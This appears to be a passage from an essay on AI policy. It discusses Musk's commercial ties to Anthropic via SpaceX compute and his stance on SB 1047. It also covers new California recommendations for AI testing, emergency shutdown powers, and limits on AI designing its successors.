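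In November, IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, which made it SpaceX's largest customer. At the same time, Musk was mocking Anthropic for fearing a superintelligence that it might itself create. He now earns more when a competitor trains bigger models, so rivalry explains less of what he says about AI companies than it did in 2024. He also now has an interest in AI development not slowing much. SB 1047 would have required SpaceX to identify a customer like Anthropic, a duty he had no reason to think about when he endorsed the bill.

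California, meanwhile, has returned to the kind of regulation Newsom vetoed. On 18 November his office published recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. The agency recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. The state would also be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Musk had called endorsing SB 1047 a hard decision, and a bill based on these recommendations would be considerably tougher. It would also be closer to the FAA, which he used to hold up as a model.
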